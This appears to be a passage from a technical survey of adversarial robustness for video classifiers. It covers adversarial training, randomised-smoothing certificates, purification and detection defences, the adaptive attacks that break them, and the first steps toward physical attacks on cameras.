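
The UCF101 experiment by Yang and colleagues is close to a small version of this test. It used the same labels throughout, two ways of combining frames and four clip lengths. It would still need a one-frame model, attacks on every frame, and a search for the smallest perturbation that works.

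## How much protection do adversarial training and certified methods give?

Adversarial training makes video models much harder to fool, but strong attacks still cause the trained models to misclassify most videos. Certified methods prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. For video, that size is far below the budgets that attack papers use. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale, and certified radii assume colours from 0 to 1.)

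### Training on attacked videos

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst input an attacker could make from each of them:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

In adversarial training, the attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most, and the engineer's outer problem is to find the weights θ that minimize the loss under that perturbation. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of videos, usually with PGD, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked batch, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

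The four-value digit classifier has a loss of 0.44 on the clean "7" and a worst loss of 0.99 within a budget of 8. Ordinary training lowers the clean loss, while adversarial training lowers the worst loss. A weight of 0.02 lets an attacker shift the score by up to 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 on every image, so adversarial training keeps that weight only if it helps separate the digits by more than this shift.

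For each weight update, adversarial training with a ten-step attack computes ten gradients for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. A convolutional network takes roughly 32 times as much computation to process a 32-frame clip as a single frame, so ten-step adversarial training on clips takes about 350 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same number of single frames.

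Kinfu and Vidal ran an early systematic study of adversarial training for video. They adapted a 3D ResNeXt-101 trained on Kinetics-700 to UCF101 and varied the budget and step size of the attack used in training. The table gives accuracy on test videos, with PGD at its most damaging step size.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
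| ε = 8, step 1.8 | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| ε = 8, step 0.9 | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| ε = 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| ε = 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| ε = 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Adaptive budget | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Budget falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
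| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |

The inner problem in adversarial training is to find the strongest attack. A step size of 1.8 does this best at ε = 8, but training on that attack gave worse results at ε = 8 than training on attacks with a badly chosen step size.

Kinfu and Vidal also conclude that training with a smaller budget than the test budget gives a more robust model. Their results support this only weakly. At a test budget of 12, training at 8 beat training at 12 by 0.1 percentage points, or about four of the 3,783 test videos. At a test budget of 8, training at 4 did worse than training at 8. Clean accuracy is a stronger argument for a smaller training budget, since it was 64.1% after training at 8 and 34.3% after training at 12.

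Their two variants train with several budgets instead of one. Adaptive training draws a budget for each batch from the even values between 0 and 12. Every ten epochs, it resets the probability of each budget in proportion to the model's loss under it, so the model trains most often on the budgets where its loss is highest. Curriculum training raises the budget during training, and it had the best results under attack at every budget in the table. Lowering the budget instead left the model with less than half the robust accuracy at ε = 8.

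Even with the rising curriculum, the model classified only 29% of videos correctly at ε = 8. The adversarially trained image classifier that Crawford and colleagues tested kept 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. CIFAR-10 has ten classes to UCF101's 101 and far more training examples, so the difference can't be attributed to video alone. Overfitting is part of the problem, as the gap between accuracy on training videos and accuracy on new ones widened over the curriculum.

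### Attacks that the training left out

A model trained against one kind of attack may have no defence against another. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested this on UCF101 with four white-box attacks: PGD with a budget of 4, a 30 × 30 rectangle in each frame, a border ten pixels wide, and 100 scattered pixels per frame. The last three could set their pixels to any colour. The final column counts only the videos that a model classified correctly both without an attack and under each of the four attacks.

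| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Rectangles only | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Both, shared layers | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Both, separate layers | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

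Training on PGD also protected against scattered pixels, and training on rectangles also protected against borders, but neither helped much against the other pair of attacks. Training on both PGD and rectangles was a compromise. Lo and Patel blame batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using their typical mean and spread. Clean videos, faint noise and bright rectangles give those values different statistics, and one layer has to average over all three.

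MultiBN keeps one set of convolutional weights but gives each of the three kinds of input its own normalisation layers. A small second network predicts the kind of input and weights the branches accordingly. This raised the share of videos that withstood every attack tested from 17.3% to 34.8%. On HMDB51, the share was only 5.0%, compared with 1.4% with shared normalisation layers.

The obvious way to attack MultiBN is to fool the second network into choosing the wrong branch, which could lower accuracy a lot. When Lo and Patel attacked the clean branch with PGD and used it to classify the result, accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 46.4% for the branch trained on PGD. Their attack on both networks together did less damage than the ordinary one. This is encouraging, but their standard attacks took only five steps, and Kinfu and Vidal object that the method has not been tested against strong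 attacks.

Kinfu and Vidal applied their adaptive sampling to types of attack as well as budgets. Training on four types raised accuracy under a frame-border attack from 0% to 80.2%, and under PGD confined to a patch from 7.0% to 67.5%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy under a flicker attack, which they left out of training, rose only from 42.3% to 53.1%. The test used 100 videos.

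Changing the architecture has brought smaller gains. Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, added a block called OUDefend to a 3D ResNet-18 to clean up its internal features. One branch enlarges the feature maps to preserve fine detail, and the other shrinks them to gather context. After adversarial training, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4 was 34.18% with the block and 33.94% without it. The gain was larger for border attacks, where the block raised accuracy from 74.81% to 81.76%. Denoising blocks designed for image networks lowered the video model's average accuracy over six attacks from 48.0% to about 42%. The paper's clean accuracy of 77.90% comes from a version trained on clean videos, so it does not measure how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

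### One-step training

The fastest form of adversarial training attacks each batch with a single step, which reduces the computation to about two gradients per update. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to other attacks.

Suppose the loss on a video is 0.5 at the start, rises to 3.0 halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget, and falls back to 0.6 at the edge. A one-step attack jumps straight to the edge, where the loss is only 0.6, so training on that example doesn't correct the high loss halfway. An attack with several small steps can stop halfway and succeed. This pattern can develop quite suddenly during one-step training, and accuracy under PGD may then collapse towards zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high.

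*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (April 2025) presents a one-step method for video called VFAT-WS. Its designers reason that perturbations mostly occupy fine detail, so a model that relies less on fine detail should be harder to attack. For each training video, the method does the following:

1. It blurs every frame to get the broad shapes, and subtracts the blurred frame from the original to get the fine detail.
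2. It moves the fine detail several frames along (six worked best) and adds it back to the unmoved shapes. Frame 7 might then have its own shapes and the detail of frame 1. This is the weakly altered version.
3. It makes a strongly altered version with a heavier blur, a longer shift, and fine detail mixed in from other videos.
4. It attacks both versions with one PGD step from a random starting point, using a budget of 8.
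5. It updates the weights to classify the weak version correctly, with and without the attack, and to give similar probabilities for the weak version and both attacked versions.

The last part of step 5 is the consistency loss. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

The paper tests nine attacks not used in training. These are the results on UCF101 for a 3D pre-activation ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant that normalises values before each convolution.

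| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | OUDefend | VFAT-WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 40.0% | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| Rectangle | 18.7% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 40.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 2.0% | 17.5% | 22.2% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial framing | 0.0% | 11.7% | 23.4% | 37.8% |
| PGD on the frame border | 2.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% | 40.6% |
| Frame saliency, one pass | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.6% | 42.1% |
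| Frame saliency, repeated | 12.6% | 27.1% | 33.4% | 37.9% |
| Sparse attack (Wei, Zhu and Su) | 6.9% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| PGD on a patch | 7.9% | 27.6% | 37.5% | 41.8% |
| Temporal translation | 4.7% | 32.9% | 36.5% | 44.7% |
| Average of the nine | 7.42% | 25.05% | 31.28% | 41.05% |

VFAT-WS scored 9.77 points higher on average than OUDefend and trained in 40 minutes instead of 236, which is the paper's claimed speed-up of nearly 490%. It was about 2.5 times as fast as plain PGD training, a more natural baseline, which took 99 minutes.

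VFAT-WS's gain over plain PGD training depends on the network. It was 16 points on the network above, 9.5 on a Video Swin transformer and only 4 on a standard 3D ResNet-18. OUDefend beat plain PGD training on just one of the three networks, as did Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive training, which suggests that earlier improvements may not carry over to other networks.

Some published accuracies can't be valid measures of robustness because they are higher under attack than on clean videos. VFAT-WS scored 44.2% on clean videos but 44.7% under the temporal-translation attack. On HMDB51, the same network with plain PGD training scored 15.4% on clean videos and 27.3% under PGD with a budget of 10. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack on the same videos can't exceed clean accuracy. Either the attacks were poorly tuned or the clean and attacked tests differed.

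Results under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that need no manual tuning, look more credible. With a budget of 10, the pre-activation network's accuracy was 39.2% after VFAT-WS and 24.3% after PGD training. But at a budget of 16, accuracy after VFAT-WS was still 37.6%, a suspiciously small drop. Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero would show whether the attack was working. Lo and Patel ran that check on MultiBN, and their unbounded attacks always succeeded.

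The paper credits VFAT-WS with reducing overfitting, but its evidence is accuracy under a one-step attack, which stays high even when catastrophic overfitting occurs. AutoAttack is a better test. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 16, a standard 3D ResNet-18 with ordinary one-step training scored about 20%, so it had not collapsed. Shifting the fine detail raised this to about 27%, and the complete method raised it to about 32%. Shifting detail without any attack in training gave only 4.7%.

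### Guarantees from random noise

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might fool the model on more videos. A certificate provides a lower limit by guaranteeing that no perturbation within a given radius of one input can change the prediction.

For large networks, the main way to get certificates is randomised smoothing. It replaces a classifier with a vote: the software adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for such a vote. It holds for any underlying network, whatever its size or design. If the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

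R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 1.0. A perturbation of that length shifts the cloud of noisy copies by two standard deviations, which at worst cuts the winner's share from 97.7% to 50%.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so the guarantee is tight, meaning that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

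Nobody can measure p exactly, so the software estimates it in stages:

1. It classifies a small batch of noisy copies to pick a candidate class.
2. It classifies a much larger fresh batch and counts the votes for that class.
3. It computes a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

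More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify. In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) tested certification on 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each and networks trained on noise and attacks. The table shows the share of images for which the ordinary vote was correct and certified to at least the given radius.

| Noise σ | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
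|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 47% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 33% | 29% | 23% | 16% |

The zeros arise partly because p is estimated from a finite number of copies. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is slightly below one, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

### From a radius to a budget per pixel

Changing all d values by ε gives an L2 norm of ε√d. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius R therefore guarantees protection only against changes of up to R/√d per value. The table shows this limit for a radius of 1.0 and the radius required for a budget of 8.

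| Input | Values | Protection per value at R = 1.0 | Radius needed for ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 4.60/255 | 1.7 |
| One 224 × 224 frame | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |
| 16 frames of 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 0.33/255 | 24.3 |
| 32 frames of 224 × 224 | 4,816,896 | 0.12/255 | 68.9 |

An 8-bit file cannot store a change of 0.12 steps, but the guarantee still covers some changes that it can store. An attacker can change up to 255² = 65,025 values by one whole step each and stay within a radius of 1.0. That is 43% of the values in the frame and 1.3% of those in the 32-frame clip.

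Certifying a budget of 8 this way is infeasible. With a limit of 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2 for the frame and 18 for the clip, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues cite a general result that smoothing certificates for norms other than L2 shrink with the square root of the input dimension.

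The comparison between a frame and a clip assumes that both have the same certified radius, but a clip could in principle have a larger one. The earlier frozen-video argument also applies to certificates. Averaging T identical frames reduces the noise by a factor of √T, so the classifier could tolerate √T times as much noise in each frame. Its certified radius could then be √T times as large, which exactly cancels the loss in the conversion.

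### Certificates for real video models

So far, video networks have not shown that advantage. Joshi and colleagues applied smoothing to a 3D ResNeXt-101 that averages its scores over consecutive runs of frames and has a clean accuracy of about 86% on UCF101. They found no earlier smoothing certificates for such models. They reported that adding noise to the videos often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", even though they had trained the network on noisy clips. The winning class got a smaller and more variable share of the votes than in their image tests, so the certified radii were smaller. Runs of 16 frames gave better certificates than runs of 8, which fits the idea that a network can average away some of the noise.

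Memory limits restricted the experiments to 1,000 noisy copies per video. At the stated failure probability of 0.001%, a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 2.3σ. For an average UCF101 video of 180 frames, shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, even a unanimous vote at σ = 1.0, the heaviest noise tried, would protect against changes of only about 0.2 steps to every value.

Joshi and colleagues report larger certified radii for both images and videos with their own method, Smooth-Reduce. It cuts overlapping crops from an image, or overlapping stretches from a video, adds separate noise to each, and combines the scores before each vote. The larger radii are doubtful because an altered pixel is repeated in every crop that includes it, so a perturbation of the original is longer when measured across all the crops together. With 16 crops, it can be about four times as long, and the certified radius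 for the original would have to shrink by the same factor. On ImageNet, the method's average radius was at most about a third larger than that of ordinary smoothing, which would not offset that reduction. Joshi and colleagues did not test the method against adaptive attacks.

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) measures perturbations by how much they change the optical flow between frames instead of the pixels. The tested model combined an image network with an LSTM. The method relies on a known limit to how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. Given that limit, checking a sufficiently fine grid of altered flows also covers every flow between the grid points, so the guarantee does not depend on random sampling.

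A gradient attack looks for the smallest change in flow that fools the model, which gives an upper limit on the safe distance. A systematic search outwards from the original gives a lower limit. For one video of a hammer throw, the lower limit reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds, while the closest successful attack was at 5,670.31, about 107 times as far away. These distances are between flows, so they do not convert into a pixel budget. Computing the gradients took about 30 minutes per frame, and as the search grew, a single improvement to the lower limit could take hours.

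## Can altered videos be cleaned or detected before they are classified?

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and screen or clean each video before classification. Several such defences stop most attacks by people who don't know about them. They do much worse against attackers who plan for them, and some have never been strongly tested against such attackers.

Attackers exploit time when they pick a weak frame or make the picture flicker. Defenders can exploit it too, because neighbouring frames of a natural video show almost the same scene, so a model's outputs for them should agree. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale.)

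### Checking that neighbouring frames agree

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built a detector on this idea. It checks each frame in four steps:

1. It estimates the optical flow, or how each part of the picture moves, from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. It moves the earlier frame's pixels along that flow to predict the current frame.
3. It runs the model on both the real frame and the predicted one.
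4. It flags the real frame if the two outputs differ too much.

The predicted frame shows the same scene but lacks the current frame's perturbation, so the model's output tends to differ between the two frames. Action recognition requires a whole clip, so for this task the detector replaces every frame with a predicted one and compares the class probabilities for the original and predicted clips.

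Xiao and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames across four tasks, in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Larger perturbations were somewhat harder to detect. For object detection, they measured the probability that an attacked frame scores as less consistent than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. With one earlier frame for comparison, this probability fell from 98.3% at a perturbation budget of 2 to 83.5% at a budget of 32. With five earlier frames, it was still 95.2% at the larger budget.

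They also tested an adaptive attack, which searches for a perturbation that produces the same wrong output on the real and predicted frames. The detection rate hardly changed. However, under the published objective, the attacker alters one frame at a time and treats the earlier frames as fixed, so they can influence the predicted frame only by distorting the estimated flow. Someone editing a stored video could instead choose the perturbations for all the frames together, so that each one moves with the scene and reappears in the prediction.

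Newer attacks that change smoothly over time usually get past the detector. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, tested the detector against the StyleFool, GEO-TRAP and U3D attacks described earlier. It caught between 9.2% and 31.2% of the altered videos, depending on the attack, model and dataset, and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of clean ones. At the low end, this is not much better than flagging videos at random. However, they used one fixed threshold, and a better-tuned one might have caught more.

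Other detectors have had less scrutiny. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) also compares adjacent frames, then removes noise within or across frames. According to a later paper on motion, discussed below, its designers did not test it against adaptive attacks. *PAT* describes a detector that needs no knowledge of the attack.

### Shuffling the frames

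Hwang and colleagues proposed temporal shuffling, a defence that relies on frame reordering disrupting perturbations more than it disrupts recognition of the video. Action-recognition models still classify most clean clips correctly when the frames are out of order, partly because a single frame is often enough to identify the action. Some motion cues also survive shuffling. On artificial videos in which only the direction of movement identified the class, a small 3D network scored 28.7% on fully shuffled clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

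Perturbations are more fragile because each frame's perturbation is suited to its position in the clip. For three of the four models tested, randomly reordering the attacked frames raised accuracy from 0.3–8.3% to above 50%. The exception was X3D, where a perturbation made for one frame also works well on nearby frames.

The final version of the defence moves short runs of frames instead of single frames, which preserves some local motion. With runs of three and a maximum shift of four, for instance, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The defence makes ten shuffled versions of the video and combines the model's predictions for them.

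| Model | Clean, shuffled | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, shuffled | Attack that allows for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

The figures are accuracies on videos that all four models classify correctly without an attack. They somewhat overstate how well the defense works, because Hwang and colleagues chose the run length and maximum shift for each model based on how well those settings worked against this same attack.

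The accuracy in the last column is also suspiciously high. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can do everything an uninformed attacker can, so accuracy in that column should be no higher than in the one before it. It is higher for all four models, which suggests the informed attack did not work properly.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker runs PGD on the cleaning step and the classifier as a single model. Two obstacles can make this attack fail even against a weak defence.

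Some cleaning steps have no useful gradient. Suppose the four-value digit classifier from the first section rounds every value to the nearest 10 before computing its score. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The gradient then has the same signs as before, and the attack with a budget of 8 again changes the image to (112, 208, 52, 98). The defence rounds this to (110, 210, 50, 100), which gives a score of −0.8, so the classifier labels the "7" as a "3".

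This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or gradient substitution. It can be used against cleaning methods in general because a cleaned video closely resembles the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged.

The other obstacle is randomness, since a gradient computed for one shuffle may be wrong for the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Against shuffling, they compute the gradient for perhaps 20 different frame orders, move each frame's gradient back to that frame's original position, and average them. The resulting perturbation works for a typical order.

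Hwang and colleagues suggest that their defence withstood averaging because there are too many possible frame orders to cover. But another of their experiments shows that an attacker doesn't need to cover them. When they put the same perturbation on every frame, the accuracy of the undefended models fell to between 8.3% and 27.5%. Shuffling the frames cannot misplace this perturbation because it is the same in every position.

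Jiang and colleagues later tested shuffling while evaluating their own defence, VideoPure. On Kinetics-400, an attack combining averaging with gradient substitution reduced the accuracy of a SlowFast model with shuffling to 3.0%, compared with 94.8% in the original paper. Both studies used a budget of 4, but the test videos and versions of the model may have differed.

A defence that repairs the estimated motion lost much of its benefit in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022) studied a model that classifies actions from optical flow alone, and noticed that attacks meant to change its predicted labels also corrupted the flow. Their defence changes each pixel value by up to 12 steps so that moving the next frame back along the estimated flow reproduces the current frame. It needs no labels or retraining.

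The table gives accuracy on UCF101 with an attack budget of 8. The stricter version of the defence also checks the flow backwards and between frames half a clip apart.

| Attack | Basic defence | Stricter defence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD that ignores the defence | 73.9% | not reported |
| Also keeps the frames consistent | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Also limits the change in flow | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient substitution | 20.5% | 25.5% |

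Without a defence, accuracy under PGD was 10.5%. The defence therefore seems to raise accuracy by 63 percentage points if the attacker ignores it, but by only 10 to 15 if the attacker uses gradient substitution. The two attacks in the middle rows were also adaptive but reduced accuracy far less, so surviving one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

### Compressing and rebuilding each frame

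JPEG compression discards fine detail but hardly helps video models. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, accuracy under PGD was 7.0% with JPEG and 6.5% without it, even though the attacker did not account for the compression.

Song and colleagues developed SecVid, a stronger form of compression, and presented it at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium. One network turns each frame into a sparse code, in which most numbers are close to zero. The software then replaces each part of the code with the nearest of 1,024 stored patterns, which is meant to erase small changes. A second network rebuilds the frame. Both networks learn from the classifier's training videos, without access to the classifier.

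In tests with the video classifiers C3D and I3D on two datasets, SecVid restored the right label for 79.2% to 100% of altered videos, depending on the attack. DiffPure, an image-cleaning method that adds random noise and then removes it, restored 53.6% to 71.3%. SecVid lowered accuracy on clean videos by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points and made classification roughly two to four times slower.

SecVid relies only slightly on temporal information. It processes frames one by one, but a training penalty discourages rebuilt frames that do not fit the motion between them. Removing that penalty lowered the share of restored videos by a few percentage points in most tests.

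All five main attacks were black-box attacks that fooled the classifier without SecVid in place. Song and colleagues argue that SecVid should stop white-box attacks just as well, because it corrects videos without changing the classifier. That does not follow, since an attacker with a copy of SecVid could compute gradients through both SecVid and the classifier, using gradient substitution for the step that swaps in stored patterns.

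To test SecVid against an attack aimed at it, the researchers covered 5% of each frame with a square of random noise, and SecVid restored 72.0% to 89.3% of those videos. The noise was not optimised against SecVid, so this was not an adaptive attack in the usual sense. SecVid also restored all the GEO-TRAP videos at every budget from 8 to 64, even though a budget of 64 allows changes of up to a quarter of the full colour range. An attack that took SecVid into account should do more damage as its budget grows.

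### Cleaning with a video diffusion model

VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to turn noise into video by removing a little noise at a time. Adding noise to an altered video should cover the perturbation, and removing it should leave a natural-looking video. VideoPure does this with ModelScope, a public text-to-video model:

1. **Encoding.** It compresses a clip of 32 frames from 4.8 million values to about 100,000.
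2. **Inversion.** It runs the generator backwards for six steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the video and the software adds noise accordingly. Ordinary inversion lets the generator rebuild the video so faithfully that the perturbation returns, so VideoPure uses the noise predicted for the first frame in every frame. The mismatch removes fine detail but keeps the main structure.
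3. **Guided denoising.** It removes the noise step by step. At each step, it adjusts its current estimate of the clean video in two ways: it pushes the estimate away from the altered input, and it makes neighbouring frames agree along the optical flow.
4. **Voting.** It decodes the seven estimates produced along the way, classifies each one and returns the most common label.

Jiang and colleagues tested two classifiers on two datasets, using about 100 videos from each. The table averages their accuracy figures over the four combinations of classifier and dataset, with a budget of 4. The version of DiffPure here uses the same video diffusion model. In the two gray-box attacks, the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. The temporal translation attack, described earlier, averages gradients over time-shifted clips.

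| Attack | JPEG | Shuffling | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Gray-box PGD | 7.0% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| Gray-box temporal translation | 8.0% | 7.7% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| PGD with gradient substitution | 6.7% | 7.0% | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Temporal translation with gradient substitution | 9.9% | 5.0% | 66.4% | 80.1% |
| Averaging with gradient substitution | 7.7% | 4.5% | 47.5% | 94.8% |
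| DiffAttack | – | – | 69.9% | 76.1% |

DiffAttack is designed to break diffusion-based defences and computes their gradients in segments to save memory. Shuffling failed against the temporal translation attack even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, presumably because this attack depends less on exact timing.

VideoPure's results have the same flaw as the original shuffling results. Adaptive PGD, in which the attacker knows about the defence, did less damage (94.8% accuracy) than gray-box PGD, in which the attacker does not (85.3%). The gap persists at larger budgets. With a budget of 16, one classifier on UCF101 had 73.3% accuracy under gray-box PGD but 100% under adaptive PGD. Black-box attacks with the same budget, transferred from one classifier to the other, cut average accuracy to 50.8% with VideoPure, compared with 48.7% with DiffPure and 32.3% without a defence. The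 high accuracy under adaptive PGD therefore came from failed attacks and overstates VideoPure's robustness.

A fairer estimate uses only the most damaging attack in the table for each classifier and dataset. VideoPure's average accuracy is then 61.5%, and DiffPure's is 47.5%. A stronger attack could lower both figures.

Tests of VideoPure's separate parts suggest why the adaptive attacks failed. With inversion alone, one classifier had 94.1% accuracy under gray-box PGD and 39.6% under the adaptive version. Adding guidance and voting raised accuracy under the adaptive attack to 100% but left gray-box accuracy at 94.1%, so the extra steps did not improve the cleaning against gray-box PGD. They made it harder for the attacker to find a useful gradient, which Jiang and colleagues say was part of their aim. An attacker could instead compute the perturbation against inversion alone and use it on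 the full defence.

VideoPure was also tested on 30 videos against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. It kept 73.3% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for DiffPure and 3.3% for shuffling. One of the attacks alone took 10.3 hours per video, which helps explain why such tests are small. VideoPure cleans a video in about 8.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure.

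In *FMVP*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) overwrite a random share of a video's pixel values with noise and train a network to fill them in, with less weight on fine detail. They report more than 87% accuracy under PGD and better results than earlier methods under an adaptive attack called DiffHammer. One version of the network trains on PGD-attacked videos, so it has an advantage when tested against PGD. The method can also flag altered videos. It ranked a PGD-attacked video as more suspicious than a clean one 98% of the time, but did so only 79% of the time for a fainter attack.

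Methods that rely on smooth motion also need closely spaced frames. Video-language models sample frames too sparsely to preserve the continuity VideoPure needs, as Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*

### Simple defences under a common test

VCR-Bench, the benchmark for video classifiers, compares simple defences across many models. Plinskiy and colleagues report robust accuracy under seven attacks, averaged over the models. The table shows results for three of them: I-FGSM (the repeated-step fast gradient sign method), I-FGSM with momentum, and an attack by Korhonen and colleagues.

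| Defence | I-FGSM | With momentum | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% |
| Flipping | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% |

The temporal median replaces each pixel value with the middle value from neighbouring frames, which is perhaps the simplest way to use the similarity between frames. It lowered accuracy under all seven attacks. A median can remove a perturbation from a single frame, but not one spread across all the frames. Rotation doesn't use neighbouring frames and did best under I-FGSM, though attacks still succeeded on 79.4% of the videos the models had classified correctly.

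How to interpret each row depends on whether the attack was adaptive. Plinskiy and colleagues say that they used adaptive attacks wherever they could compute or approximate a defence's gradient and marked the other cases as non-adaptive, but the published table has no such marks. Attackers can compute or approximate gradients through all six defences, so by that rule every row should be adaptive. The 5.3% for shuffling under I-FGSM is consistent with this, because it is close to what adaptive attacks left in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and far below the 81.1% under gray-box PGD. The much higher figures under the Korhonen attack are harder to interpret, since they could mean either that the defences work against it or that the attack was not adapted to them.

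The table omits four defences that the software supports: VideoPure, another purifier called FreqPure, randomised smoothing and JPEG compression. It therefore provides no independent check on VideoPure, which has the highest reported accuracy under adaptive attack and the clearest signs that those attacks failed.

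## Do the attacks work against real cameras and vehicles?

Some attacks work on real cameras and vehicles, but much less reliably than tests on research models suggest. In the first large-scale test of traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack never worked. In 2026, researchers disrupted a phone camera and a home security camera with pulsed light, misled depth cameras with stripes, and reported hiding a car from a licence-plate camera's software.

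Most of the attacks described so far edit a video after the camera has recorded it. An attacker who can only change the scene, with a sticker or a lamp, has much less control over what the model receives.

### From a file to a scene

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and sunlight and shadow alter the colours it does print. Distance removes detail. With a lens whose focal length equals 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 75 pixels at 10 metres and 19 at 40 metres. The camera then changes the picture before any vision model receives it. Kühr and colleagues (2024) list denoising, cropping and tone mapping among the steps on the sensor chip alone. Video compression may discard more detail afterwards.

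A change of a few brightness steps is easily lost before the image reaches the model, so physical attacks mostly use bold patterns. People can see these patterns but still recognise the sign or car underneath. Because the patterns are visible, many physical attacks fall outside the strict definition of an adversarial example.

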